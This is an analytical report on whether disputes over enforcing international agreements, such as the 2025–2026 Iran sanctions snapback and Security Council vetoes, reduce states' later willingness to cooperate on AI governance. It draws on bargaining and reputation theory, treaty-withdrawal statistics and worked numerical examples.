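# How disputed enforcement of international agreements affects later cooperation on AI

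## What is a disputed enforcement action, and what would count as spillover?

On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a United Nations Security Council resolution that would have let a panel of experts keep monitoring sanctions against Iran for another year. Russia's ambassador said the draft had no legal basis, The National reported. Nine days later China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that China and the United States had agreed to set up a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI) and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents (*Urgent*, 2026).

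China refused to help enforce one security agreement, saying the enforcement was unlawful, and within days made a new arrangement with the most powerful supporter of that enforcement. Disputes over enforcement may not affect cooperation on other issues. Or the new arrangement, a dialogue and a contact channel, may have required so little of either side that the dispute could not disrupt it, in which case a binding AI agreement with inspections and penalties would fare worse. We need to define what would count as evidence before we can tell which explanation is right.

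### Agreement, compliance, verification, enforcement

Suppose two states agree to keep at most 500 missiles each, and each fixes a unique tag to every missile it keeps. The tagging method comes from *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and VERTIC, a London research centre on verification.

The agreement is the promise to stop at 500. Compliance is behaviour that matches the promise, so a state with 480 missiles complies and a state with 510 does not, whether or not anyone else knows the count. Verification is collecting and assessing evidence about compliance. Tags make verification less work because inspectors can visit sites at random instead of counting the whole arsenal, and any untagged missile is a violation. Enforcement is what others do to a state once they find, or believe, that it has broken the agreement.

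Writers on AI agreements separate verification from enforcement. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat verification as the detection of violators, whom somebody else must then penalise or stop. They note the same division in nuclear affairs, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what states do with nuclear material and passes apparent breaches to governments, mainly through the Security Council. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) excludes enforcement from its scope. Baker and colleagues list some enforcement options, almost any of which a rival power could call illegal: answering a breach in kind, sanctions, export controls, withdrawing security guarantees or shared AI benefits, and cyber or physical attack.

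Verification and enforcement sometimes overlap. A challenge inspection, which one state demands because it suspects another of cheating, collects evidence but also amounts to a public accusation. UNIDIR and VERTIC call it the most contentious type of inspection. Baker and colleagues mention chips that would block forbidden work, which would verify a rule and enforce it at the same time.

A disputed enforcement action is a penalty, inspection, sanction or use of force that a state justifies by an agreement or a mandate, and whose legality or scope another major party rejects. A mandate is the authority a body gives states or officials to act, and the limits on that authority. We specify a major party because the accused state nearly always objects, so we learn little from its objection alone. We learn more from the objections of powers whose cooperation everyone will need again.

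### How the Security Council authorises sanctions and force

Many of the best-known disputes concern mandates from the UN Security Council. The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms.

The Security Council's coercive powers are in Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Under Article 41, it may then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport links and diplomatic relations. Under Article 42, it may take military action "as may be necessary" if it considers that those measures have failed or would fail, so it need not try sanctions first. Under Article 25, UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions.

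A decision of this sort needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. The United Nations explains in *Voting System* that a permanent member that is unhappy with a text but does not want to block it can abstain and let it pass. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, a note on Council procedure, gives the extreme case of Resolution 2504 of 2020, which passed with one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining. A government can therefore allow an action without endorsing it, and later complain about what others did with the permission.

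Votes on procedure also need nine members in favour, but the veto does not apply to them, as Security Council Report notes in *UN Security Council Working Methods*. The Iran dispute shows the difference. In June 2026 Russia and China opposed holding a meeting on the sanctions, but they lost by 11 votes to 2 with two abstentions and the meeting went ahead, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. In September the Council again divided 11 to 2 with two abstentions, this time over the panel's mandate. That was a matter of substance, so the veto applied and the resolution failed.

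Under a snapback rule, sanctions that the Security Council has lifted return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained such a rule, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto, because restoring the sanctions required no vote. Britain, France and Germany triggered the rule in August 2025, but Russia and China deny that they did so validly.

States can also use force in self-defence without a Council vote. Article 51 preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, and requires states to report their actions immediately.

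### Disputes over facts, authority and scope

Suppose inspectors find one of the missiles without a tag, and its owner replies that the tag fell off in transit or that the object is a training dummy. This is a dispute over the facts, and it need not involve bad faith. UNIDIR and VERTIC want any process for handling accusations to distinguish genuine accusations from those that rest on ambiguous information or serve a political purpose, and deliberate breaches from accidental ones. Disputes over AI would also raise the question of who was responsible. Baker and colleagues ask how anyone would establish whether a cloud company or its customer had broken a rule, and whether a government backed the company.

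If everyone accepts that the missile is illegal but a third power denies that the accuser had any right to impose a penalty, the dispute is over authority. The snapback dispute is largely of this type. Russia told the Council in September 2025 that there were "no legal or political or procedural reasons" to invoke the mechanism, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Britain's ambassador said a year later that the sanctions "remain fully in force".

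A dispute over scope arises when the enforcer had permission to act but, in the objector's view, went beyond it. For example, the treaty allowed the accuser to seize the untagged missile, but the accuser bombed the factory. Article 42 leaves plenty of room for such disputes because the phrase "as may be necessary" sets no standard for necessity and gives nobody the job of judging it once military action has begun. The usual example is the NATO air campaign in Libya in 2011.

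The distinction matters in practice because better evidence can settle only disputes about evidence. On 10 September 2026, the IAEA's governing board called on Iran to remedy its non-compliance with its inspection obligations. Russia and China still cast their vetoes a week later. Their stated objection concerned the Council's power to act, which no inspector's report could have resolved. An AI agreement with excellent verification could face the same kind of dispute if its parties had not settled who may punish whom.

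### How far the effect travels

Spillover is an effect of one dispute on a state's willingness to join or carry out a different agreement. It can travel three distances.

The most limited form of spillover stays within the same dispute. A government that regards sanctions as void will refuse to appoint experts to monitor them, and the veto of September 2026 is an example. This barely counts as spillover, because the government is only acting consistently with its view of the sanctions.

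A wider form of spillover occurs when the objector becomes less cooperative in the same institution on unrelated business, such as a peacekeeping force or sanctions on a different country. Darya Dolzikova, a nuclear policy researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, argued in RUSI's *Snapback* (2025) that the dispute over the return of sanctions would do this kind of harm. Permanent members had refused to accept the outcome of a Security Council vote, which she believed to be unprecedented, and she expected "irreparable damage" to the Council's legitimacy. Her argument is serious, but she made it within days of the sanctions' return, so it is a prediction without evidence from later votes.

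The most distant spillover involves a change of subject as well, such as from Iranian uranium to AI. The effect is probably weaker here, if only because different people are involved. UN ambassadors argued over the panel of experts. The AI dialogue came out of trade talks, and a Chinese vice premier and the US Treasury secretary lead it, as Global Times reported in *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

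A later agreement at any of these distances can have one of four outcomes. The simplest is refusal, where the state votes no or does not sign. The state may also accept narrower terms, joining only after negotiators have removed whatever it fears. For example, the text may provide for findings without penalties, or expire after a year unless every party renews it.

A state may also remain a formal member of an agreement without implementing it. Iran stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, but denied inspectors access to those sites, as RUSI's Dolzikova describes. An institution can likewise exist formally without functioning. The Iran panel had a mandate but no members. UN officials proposed eight candidates in April 2026, and diplomats told The National that China and Russia rejected them all.

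The remaining outcome is no change, meaning that the agreement goes ahead on the terms it would have had anyway. Those terms are hard to establish. A veto is visible, but a narrowed text looks like the result of ordinary bargaining, and a proposal that diplomats never put forward because they expect a refusal leaves no record.

### Telling spillover from rivalry

Russia, China and the United States had many reasons to obstruct one another before any particular enforcement dispute. Four tests help distinguish the effects of a dispute from hostility that already existed, though none is conclusive on its own.

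To count as spillover, a change in behaviour has to come after the dispute. Russia's veto of the panel monitoring North Korea therefore can't be counted as damage that snapback did to expert panels, although Britain's ambassador compared it with the September vetoes. Russia cast that veto in March 2024, seventeen months before anyone triggered snapback, so something earlier must have turned Russia against such panels.

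By this test, the September 2026 announcement was not a response to the vetoes. The Chinese and American governments had already agreed in May to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), and the announcement continued that plan. The May agreement did come about eight months after the disputed return of sanctions, so that dispute had not prevented it. Passing the test proves less than failing it, because other events happen in the meantime. For example, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again between snapback and the vetoes.

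**Stated reasons.** A government that refuses an agreement because of an earlier enforcement action will often say so, and Russia did tie its September veto to the legal status of the sanctions. Silence or a different explanation counts somewhat against spillover. For example, in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Donald Trump said that he did not want to open American AI work to China because "we're leading by a lot", a reason unrelated to Iran or the Security Council. Stated reasons can mislead, however, because a government with a less respectable motive has a strong incentive to cite legal principle instead.

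**Other critics.** Several states usually object to the same action, some with less at stake than others. If the action itself made states less cooperative, it should have affected all of them. In September 2025, Pakistan voted with Russia and China to continue Iran's sanctions relief, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. A year later, it abstained on the panel's mandate rather than voting against it. Somalia, which had voted against continued relief in 2025, also abstained, Gulf News reported in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Voting with Russia in 2025 evidently did not commit a state to opposing the panel. However, Pakistan was trying to mediate between Iran and the United States at the time, so it had its own reason to avoid offending either.

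A state may have a **direct interest** that would have led it to make the same choice even if the disputed action had never taken place. This could well be true of Russia's veto. Britain accused Russia of receiving Iranian-designed drones for its war in Ukraine, and the American representative said that the panel would have exposed forbidden military cooperation between Iran and its partners. A government in that position would oppose the panel whether or not it thought snapback was lawful, so Russia's vote is not evidence that its legal objection is sincere, though it may be.

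The last test is the hardest to pass. When a state's grievance and its interests both favor refusal, as Russia's did, its refusal is weak evidence of spillover. The evidence would be much stronger if a state turned down an agreement it otherwise wanted and blamed an earlier enforcement action. If a state had such a grievance but signed anyway, that would be good evidence against spillover, provided that the agreement imposed some obligation on it.

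## Why might a state refuse later agreements?

Suppose the accuser in the missile example bombs the factory, although the treaty only allowed it to seize the untagged missile, and a third power protests. Two years later, the same governments draft an AI agreement with inspectors in data centres and penalties for forbidden work. The third power would gain from joining but might still refuse, and what would persuade it to join depends on its reason for refusing.

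### What the objector concludes, and what it wants

The third power may refuse because it has learned that an enforcer can stretch a mandate. If officials read "seize" to cover "destroy", they can read the AI agreement just as generously. The third power can worry about this without suspecting anyone's motives, since the accuser may have honestly believed that the factory held fifty more missiles and that seizing one would achieve nothing. If this is its only concern, tighter wording might win back its cooperation.

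A state may refuse a later agreement because it doubts the accuser's good faith. If it believes the accuser wanted a factory gone all along, tighter wording won't help much, because a government that wants a pretext can find one in almost any text. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) recounts that Soviet leaders refused on-site inspections in the early Cold War because they expected spying. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied that the United States would use inspections for espionage, Nikita Khrushchev replied, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." Fearon does not trace this distrust to any earlier enforcement dispute, so the case is evidence that doubts about good faith can block an agreement, but not that enforcement disputes create those doubts.

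Blandford (2011) argues in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* that after the Second World War states signalled restraint by binding themselves to security institutions, so a state that breaks a security commitment looks unrestrained and therefore dangerous. In his account, rivals respond by forming hostile alliances, arming, and withdrawing informal cooperation. If he is right, a disputed enforcement action could damage a dialogue or contact channel as well as a treaty. However, the argument applies only where the objecting state really regards the action as a breach.

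The third power might also refuse an agreement that it trusts and wants, to punish the accuser for the bombing and, it hopes, deter it from doing the same again. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, offer a way to tell such retaliation from real mistrust. A state that mistrusts a partner cuts cooperation where the partner could hurt it most, while a state that wants to punish cuts cooperation where it can hurt the partner most. They point out that the United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization, where it had the most leverage, over human rights, but did not at the same time threaten to keep China out of environmental or arms agreements.

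Downs and Jones wrote about states that punish a rule-breaker, but the test applies equally well to states that punish an enforcer. It suggests that an objector will refuse an AI agreement in retaliation only if the enforcer wants that agreement more than the objector does. A retaliating state can also be expected to link its refusal publicly to the bombing, because the refusal won't deter anyone if nobody sees the connection. Retaliation can be expected to end once the enforcer has apologised or made amends in some other way, whereas mistrust could continue after an apology.

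The remaining reason is domestic politics. A leader who has repeatedly told voters that inspectors were saboteurs will find it awkward to invite inspectors in under a later agreement. *Strategies of Contestation* (Morse and Pratt 2022) explains why leaders put themselves in this position. It describes how the Trump administration responded when the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court asked to investigate alleged American war crimes in Afghanistan. Rather than play the matter down, the administration publicly attacked the court and imposed sanctions on its officials, presenting itself as the protector of American citizens.

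In a survey experiment with American respondents, Morse and Pratt tested how a government might respond when accused of breaking international rules on torture, trade or chemical weapons. It could apologise, shift the blame or attack the rules. Each response raised support for the government, but among people with different views on foreign policy. A leader whose supporters dislike international institutions therefore has a reason to start a dispute with one. The experiment did not measure what happens when such a leader later signs a new agreement. The earlier dispute would plausibly hurt the leader then, though a change of leader might remove that harm altogether.

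### Why the accuser may refuse too

The accuser may also refuse later agreements, because it has learned that the other side had a prohibited missile. If it expects similar cheating on AI, it will want intrusive inspections and quick penalties, or no agreement at all. If a third power blocked the penalty, the accuser will be even more pessimistic, because it will also expect cheating to go unpunished.

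The same dispute can thus persuade one government that enforcement is too strong and another that it is too weak. A narrower mandate would reassure the first government but alarm the second. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem early in the Cold War. The Truman and Eisenhower administrations argued that arms control without on-site inspection was unenforceable and therefore dangerous, Fearon notes, while the Soviet Union rejected on-site inspection as a cover for spying. In 1963 they avoided the problem for nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each could detect without entering the other's territory.

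However, states can also use fear of cheating as an excuse. Fearon argues that monitoring was not the main obstacle to agreement in the 1950s. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not indefinitely match American military output, and he was waiting for better terms before giving up that bargaining power.

A state that refuses later agreements with a state it accuses of a violation may only harm itself. *The limits of reputation on compliance* (Brewster, 2009) makes this point about agreements that need nearly everyone to take part, such as those on climate change or nuclear weapons. Shutting a violator out of the next climate treaty would harm the climate more than the original violation did. The same is probably true of an agreement to prevent some dangerous use of AI, because a state with advanced AI is a bigger problem outside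 the agreement than inside it.

### Bargaining harder because the deal will last

Dulles's reasoning is central to Fearon's theory. Earlier theorists had mostly asked how states keep a bargain, and answered with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but if both cheat, both end up worse off than if neither had. If they play repeatedly and care enough about the future, the threat of retaliation can keep them from cheating. Fearon objects that states must agree on a bargain before they can keep one. They nearly always have many possible bargains to choose from, and each side prefers a different one.

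His model therefore has two stages. In the first, two states face two possible agreements, and each prefers a different one. Each state holds out for the one it prefers, and both are worse off without an agreement until one gives in. In the second stage, carrying out the chosen agreement is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If either state catches the other cheating, cooperation ends for good.

It helps to begin with the second stage, because the states look ahead to it while they bargain. A cheater gains until the other side notices and responds, and after that it loses the agreement for ever. Write *z* for what a state gets from the agreement each year, *a* for what it gets while it cheats undetected, *c* for the yearly cost of having no cooperation, *L* for the time the other side needs to detect and answer cheating, and *d* for the rate at which governments discount the future. The state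 keeps its word if

*d* × *L* ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)]

and the agreement holds if this is true for both states.

Suppose that a state gets 2 a year while its cheating goes undetected, loses 1 a year after the agreement breaks down, and discounts the future at 10 percent a year. If each side gets 0.5 a year from the agreement, it holds as long as cheating is detected within about 6.9 years. If the terms are unequal and one side gets only 0.2, the limit drops to about 5.1 years, because that side has less to lose. Fearon does not consider abusive enforcement, but it would presumably have a similar effect. A state that expects the enforcer to abuse its powers expects to get less from the agreement, so it has more reason to cheat, and its partners can see this.

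If neither version of the agreement would hold, the states have no reason to bargain seriously. They would do no worse by holding out indefinitely, or by signing an agreement and ignoring it. Fearon expects one of three things in such cases: talks about how to make monitoring possible, vague agreements that serve other political purposes, or no talks at all.

The surprising result concerns agreements that would hold. Let *x* be the better deal and *y* the worse one from the first state's point of view, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the two states' yearly costs of going without. If they don't settle at once, the average wait is

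(*x* − *y*) / (*d* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

In one of Fearon's examples, the difference between the two deals is worth 1 a year, each side loses 5 a year without an agreement, and both discount the future at 10 percent. The average wait for an agreement is one year, and the two sides have a 63 percent chance of settling within that year. If the discount rate is 5 percent instead, so that both sides care more about the future, the average wait doubles to two years and the chance of settling in the first year falls to about 39 percent.

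A government that gives more weight to the future has two reasons to hold out for better terms. It gains more from them, since a permanent advantage of 1 a year is worth 10 in total to a government that discounts the future at 10 percent a year, but 20 to one that discounts at 5 percent. It also loses less by waiting, since cooperation that starts next year is worth nearly as much to it as cooperation that starts now. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies, and they let the American negotiators' legal deadline pass three times. Fearon argues that they bargained so hard because they expected the result to bind them.

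A disputed enforcement action gives states more to bargain over. Before the bombing, few diplomats would have spent months negotiating who decides that a seizure is insufficient. Afterwards, the third power knows how much that clause could harm it. If the AI agreement is meant to last for decades, that power has a strong reason to hold out for the version it prefers. To an outsider, several years of holding out look the same as a refusal. Making an agreement more durable can therefore make it harder to conclude. Fearon's model implies that states settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will be short-lived, which is an argument for temporary agreements, though the parties would have to bargain again when each one expired.

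The model has only two possible agreements, and the result may depend on that. If states can split the difference, they agree at once in some models, but in others long delays persist because states hold out to show that they can withstand the delay. Punishment in the model also consists only of ending cooperation. There are no bombings or false accusations, so states can't dispute the enforcement itself.

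Fearon also argues that governments rarely start serious negotiations when they expect an agreement to be unenforceable. A researcher who studies only negotiations that took place will therefore find little fear of cheating and wrongly conclude that it hardly matters. The same researcher would miss fear of abusive enforcement just as easily.

### How far a reputation travels

A state that objects to how one agreement was enforced may refuse later ones because it expects the enforcer to stretch its mandate or act in bad faith. Whether a dispute over missiles can damage an agreement on AI depends on how far the state extends that expectation to other subjects.

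Downs and Jones argue that a state can have different reputations under different agreements, because it keeps some much better than others and its partners notice. They set out to correct the traditional view that a state has a single reputation for keeping its word, which any breach damages everywhere. The United States, for example, is behind on its UN dues but pays its NATO bills, and officials at each organization know its record there and have little use for an average of the two.

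Downs and Jones explain the difference by the burden of compliance, which varies with recessions, elections and security scares. A state breaks an agreement when the burden exceeds the agreement's value to it. For example, a state might have a fishing treaty worth 3 and a trade treaty worth 20. If a recession raises the burden of each from 1 to 5, the state drops the fishing treaty and keeps the trade treaty. Its trading partners have no cause for alarm, because they could have predicted both decisions.

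A breach should therefore change expectations only about agreements that the state values no more highly than the one it broke, and only if the same or similar pressures affect how hard they are to comply with. When Haitian forces turned back American troops at Port-au-Prince, an American official lamented the blow to US credibility. But Downs and Jones doubt that anyone in Germany worried about the American security guarantee, since nobody there thought Washington valued its commitments to Haiti and Germany equally.

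Under this theory, a breach can affect cooperation on other subjects. Downs and Jones suspect that security agreements are unusually closely tied to other agreements, because a major shock to security also affects trade and human rights. They concede that little is known about which agreements become harder to keep at the same time. They also concede that the theory is demanding, because governments would have to track the reliability of every partner in every agreement and estimate how similar the agreements are.

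Applying this to an enforcer extends their theory, which concerns whether a state will keep its promises, to the third power's question of whether the accuser will stay within its authority. The condition about similar pressures also applies well here. If the accuser bombed the factory because it feared an imminent missile attack, the bombing's relevance to an AI agreement depends on whether that agreement could produce a similar emergency. A secret project that seemed close to a decisive military advantage might produce one, but a late report on safety testing would not.

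The condition about value is less straightforward. In the original theory, a state that values an agreement highly tolerates more before breaking it, so high stakes are reassuring. An enforcer that cares a lot about AI has more to lose if the agreement collapses, but it also has more to fear from a violation, and so more reason to exceed its mandate to stop one. High stakes could therefore make an enforcer either more careful or more dangerous, and Downs and Jones do not establish which.

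Guzman's *Reputation and International Law* (2006) starts with a simpler model, in which a state has one reputation for complying with international law. That reputation is the largest loss observers expect the state to accept in order to comply. They might expect a state with a good reputation to comply if it loses no more than 10 by doing so, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only if it loses no more than 4. They revise this estimate only when the state surprises them. If the state with the good reputation breaks a rule when following it would have meant a loss of 7, its reputation suffers. If following the rule would have meant a loss of 15, its reputation stays the same because observers expected the breach.

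If enforcers work the same way, a rival that always expected the accuser to overreach would learn little from the bombing. It should most affect governments that had trusted the accuser. By the same logic, a minor abuse committed for a minor benefit could damage trust more than a drastic step in an emergency, when most governments would have done the same.

Guzman's position is closer to that of Downs and Jones than the phrase "one reputation" suggests. He calls their claim that a state has several reputations plausible and says that reputation would still matter within each area. In a later book, which Brewster quotes, he compares the effect of a violation to ripples on a lake, strongest at the point of impact and weaker further out. The disagreement is over whether a violation has any effect on a state's reputation in areas far removed from it.

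Brewster thinks that when a state breaks one agreement, observers often don't expect it to break others. For example, if a newly elected Green government broke a trade agreement that limits environmental regulation, observers would expect it to keep its environmental agreements better than its predecessor had. They would learn what the government wants, but little about its respect for law in general.

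She also objects that governments, not states, make decisions, and governments change. A president near the end of a term will be out of office for most of the harm a bad reputation causes, and so has less reason to protect the country's reputation. Observers may also expect a new government to behave differently. Brewster considers whom or what other countries might blame for the detention of suspected terrorists at Guantánamo Bay. If they blamed the Bush administration, an election could repair most of the damage. If they blamed American voters, the repair would take longer. If they blamed a constitution that gives the president wide discretion in wartime, the repair might require a change to that system or a long record of restraint. The third power must also decide whom or what to blame for the bombing, and its answer may determine whether it waits for the next election or gives up on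 agreements with the accuser altogether.

Brewster's most damaging criticism is that Guzman's theory can explain anything. When the United States broke trade rules by raising steel tariffs in 2002, the theory was compatible with either a large loss of reputation across all kinds of agreement or a tiny loss confined to politically sensitive industries. The same criticism would apply to a theory of spillover if its supporters decided which agreements were related only after the fact.

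### Contesting the charge

In practice, accused governments contest the accusation, although theories of reputation tend to assume that everyone knows what happened. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) distinguish three replies. A government can deny the facts, attack the legitimacy of the law or the institution behind it, or argue that special circumstances make the law inapplicable. They ran survey experiments about alleged military aggression and human rights abuses, first with the American public and then with foreign policy professionals from around the world, whom they recruited through LinkedIn.

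Denials and appeals to special circumstances made the American respondents less willing to punish the accused government, while attacks on the law itself had no significant effect. When an international organisation contradicted the government's claim, denials no longer had an effect, but appeals to special circumstances kept some of theirs. The professionals responded in broadly the same way, though there were signs that those from richer and poorer parts of the world reacted differently.

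An enforcer accused of exceeding its mandate can use the same replies. It can hardly deny that it bombed the factory, so it will probably say that the situation left it no choice. If the experimental results apply here, an international organisation will find that argument the hardest to rebut, and many governments may never see the bombing as an abuse. But the experiments measured willingness to punish, so they don't show whether anyone would still sign an agreement with the accused.

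*Compliance and Contestation* (Morse and Pratt, 2019) explains how a dispute over an accusation can itself weaken the institution that made it. The paper proposes that a state's reply depends on how much it has invested in that institution. A state that values the institution will tend to say that the violation was accidental, to avoid weakening it. Sweden, for example, sent two asylum seekers to Egypt in 2001, where the authorities tortured them. It largely accepted the findings of the UN Human Rights Committee, but said that Egypt had misled it. A state with little invested will tend to present itself as a victim of bias. When the World Anti-Doping Agency accused Russia of running a state doping programme, Russian officials called the charge baseless and said that the agency's chairman had overstepped his authority at the behest of Western states.

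If an accused state convinces others that its accuser is biased, they will doubt the accuser as well as the accusation. The dispute can then affect later agreements, whatever governments think of the accused state. Suppose the owner of an untagged missile persuades half the world that the inspectorate takes orders from its rival. Any AI agreement that relies on the same inspectorate then starts at a disadvantage, even among governments that have no opinion about the missile.

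### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that joining an agreement is worth 10 to a state, but that the state loses 40 if an enforcer turns the agreement against it. The state puts the chance of that at 0.1, so its expected loss is 4 and joining is worth 6 on balance.

After the bombing, the state raises its estimate of the chance of hostile enforcement to 0.3. The expected loss rises to 12 while the benefit of the agreement stays at 10, so joining is worth −2 and the state refuses. If the negotiators then narrow the mandate so that an enforcer can inflict a loss of at most 20 instead of 40, the expected loss falls to 6 and joining is worth 4. The state joins, even though it still puts the chance of hostile enforcement at 0.3.

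For an AI agreement, the effect depends on how closely the state connects it with the missile treaty. Let *r* measure that connection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and suppose the chance of hostile enforcement is 0.1 + 0.2*r*. If the possible loss is 40, joining is worth 6 − 8*r*, so the state refuses only if *r* is above 0.75. If the possible loss is 20, joining is worth 8 − 4*r*, which is positive for every *r*, so the state always joins.

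| Relatedness (*r*) | Chance of hostile enforcement | Value of joining, possible loss 40 | Value of joining, possible loss 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.30 | −2 | 4 |

In this example, the state's expectations worsen a little whenever *r* is above zero, but its decision changes only when *r* is near the top of its range. A dispute can therefore damage trust without stopping any agreement. A state with less to gain from joining would refuse at a lower value of *r*.

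The example covers only what the state expects of the enforcer. If signing also did the leader domestic political damage equivalent to 3, the value of joining would fall to 3 − 8*r*, and the state would refuse once *r* exceeded 0.375, half the previous threshold. The chance to retaliate would add a benefit to staying out, and could lead a state to refuse an agreement that is otherwise worth joining.

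In the example, staying out is worth zero, but a powerful state can attack or sanction a country that has signed nothing. If a non-member faces a 0.2 chance of the same loss of 40, staying out is worth −8, and even a distrustful state would do better by joining, which is worth −2. Some agreements may attract members because they restrain an enforcer that would otherwise act alone.

The example also doesn't consider whether the enforcer would agree to the change. Halving the harm an enforcer can do to an innocent state also halves the harm it can do to a cheat, so the change that persuades the objector to return could make the accuser leave. The chance of hostile enforcement might also fall after a dispute, if the accuser suffered serious consequences for the bombing and does not want to go through that again.

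*r* is the hardest number to defend, because anyone who can choose it after a state has signed or refused can explain every refusal with a high value and every signature with a low one. Brewster makes essentially the same complaint about reputation. A useful estimate must be made before the state decides and must rest on features that others can check: whether the two agreements share an enforcer and an inspectorate, whether they permit similar penalties, and whether the same kind of emergency could arise under both.

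## What do statistics and surveys show?

The closest thing to a measurement of spillover comes from research on states that leave treaties. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023, *American Journal of Political Science*) examines whether leaving one treaty makes it harder for a state to find partners for others, including treaties on different subjects. As far as Schmidt knows, it contains the first statistical evidence that ending a commitment harms cooperation on other subjects.

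### When a state leaves a treaty

Schmidt used the United Nations' public register of treaties for 1945 to 2010, which records 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties. On 572 occasions, a state left a treaty while the other members remained bound. He concentrated on the 222 cases in which that state was the first to leave, because one exit tends to prompt others and states that expect more exits may change their behaviour in advance.

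For each exit, he took the treaties that the leaving state had already ratified and counted how many of them other states ratified each year. He then compared members of the treaty the state had left with similar non-members. In a small example he gives, members ratify an average of 1.5 of these treaties before the exit and 0.5 afterwards, while non-members go from 1 to 0.5. He attributes the members' extra drop of 0.5 to the exit.

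In the real data, members' ratifications fell by 7.9 percent relative to those of non-members over seven years. Without the exit, the average treaty's roughly 25 members would have made 368 ratifications alongside the departing country in that time, so the exit reduced the total by about 29. The loss was larger when a major power left or when the treaty had many members. It was about the same whether or not the departing country changed its leader, which counts against Brewster's suggestion that an election might repair much of the damage.

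To check whether the exits were only a symptom of relations that were already getting worse, Schmidt repeated the analysis as if each exit had happened two years earlier, and found no significant drop before the real exit. This makes existing hostility a less likely explanation, though the test can't rule out a quarrel that broke out at the same time as the exit.

Non-members did not ratify fewer treaties with the state that withdrew. This is hard to explain with theories of reputation, because everyone can see a withdrawal, and outsiders should have learned just as much about that state's reliability. Schmidt concludes that withdrawing damages relations with the states left behind. After Charles de Gaulle said in 1966 that American troops must leave France, President Johnson forbade reprisals, but senior American and West German officials still pushed for tougher terms to punish France.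 The Soviet Union, which had lost nothing, said it would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France. From 1966, NATO members ratified fewer treaties with France relative to non-members, but this effect had disappeared by 1972.

If disputed enforcement works the same way, the states most likely to refuse later agreements are those bound by the mandate that the enforcer stretched. Security Council mandates bind every UN member, so in those cases this does little to identify which states are likely to refuse.

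The evidence that leaving a treaty on one subject harms cooperation on others is weaker than the main result. Schmidt put economic and security treaties in one group, because an exit from them directly hurts the other members, and human rights and environmental treaties in another. Exits from the first group reduced cooperation in the second by much more than the reverse. But the effects across groups became smaller when he removed treaties that belong to both. Of the 222 exits, 121 were from economic treaties and only 9 were from security treaties, so the finding is mostly about trade and similar matters. An AI agreement would probably fall in the economic and security group, and the effect within that group was pronounced.

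Enforcing a treaty also differs from leaving one in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. Nearly all the exits were lawful, and only two broke the treaty's own rules on notice. In one of those, Britain gave four days' warning instead of three months before leaving a European agreement on visas for refugees. If lawful exits do this much damage, an action that other states consider illegal might do more. Schmidt expects that his figures are too low, because the register omits states that simply stop complying. But enforcement might do less damage than leaving, because the enforcer stays in the agreement and says it is defending it, and some members will agree.

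Cooperation as a whole often survives even where exits from agreements damage relations. Schmidt (2024) argues in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law* that an exit pushes the remaining members to reform the treaty but hinders negotiations elsewhere. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that withdrawals in general do not bring an end to international organisations, though a founding member's departure can hasten an organisation's end. Public support around the world for international cooperation also seems to stay largely intact when the United States pulls out of an agreement, according to Arias in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow*.

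### Does enforcement put states off joining?

States might avoid any agreement with penalties if they feared abusive enforcement. Downs (1998) tested a version of this idea in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*. Some scholars, whom he calls transformationalists, argue that enforcement makes states less willing to join an agreement and makes those that do join treat one another as adversaries. These scholars would rather start with an agreement that includes nearly every state, has vague obligations and no penalties, and requires near-unanimity for decisions. They expect discussion to persuade governments over time to want more cooperation.

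Downs and his colleagues examined fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten set out specific penalties or procedures for imposing them. The researchers also scored each agreement's depth, meaning how much it had changed its members' behaviour. Deeper agreements generally had stronger enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74 between the two, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

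This shows that states accept enforcement, but not that they remain as willing to join agreements that have it. To examine that question, Downs compared fourteen agreements that followed the transformationalist approach with seven that had started with fewer states and much stronger enforcement. The median agreement among the seven was 53 percent deeper than the median among the fourteen, and nearly a third of the fourteen seemed to have achieved nothing. The seven had also increased their membership by an average of 308 percent, so enforcement evidently had not deterred every potential new member.

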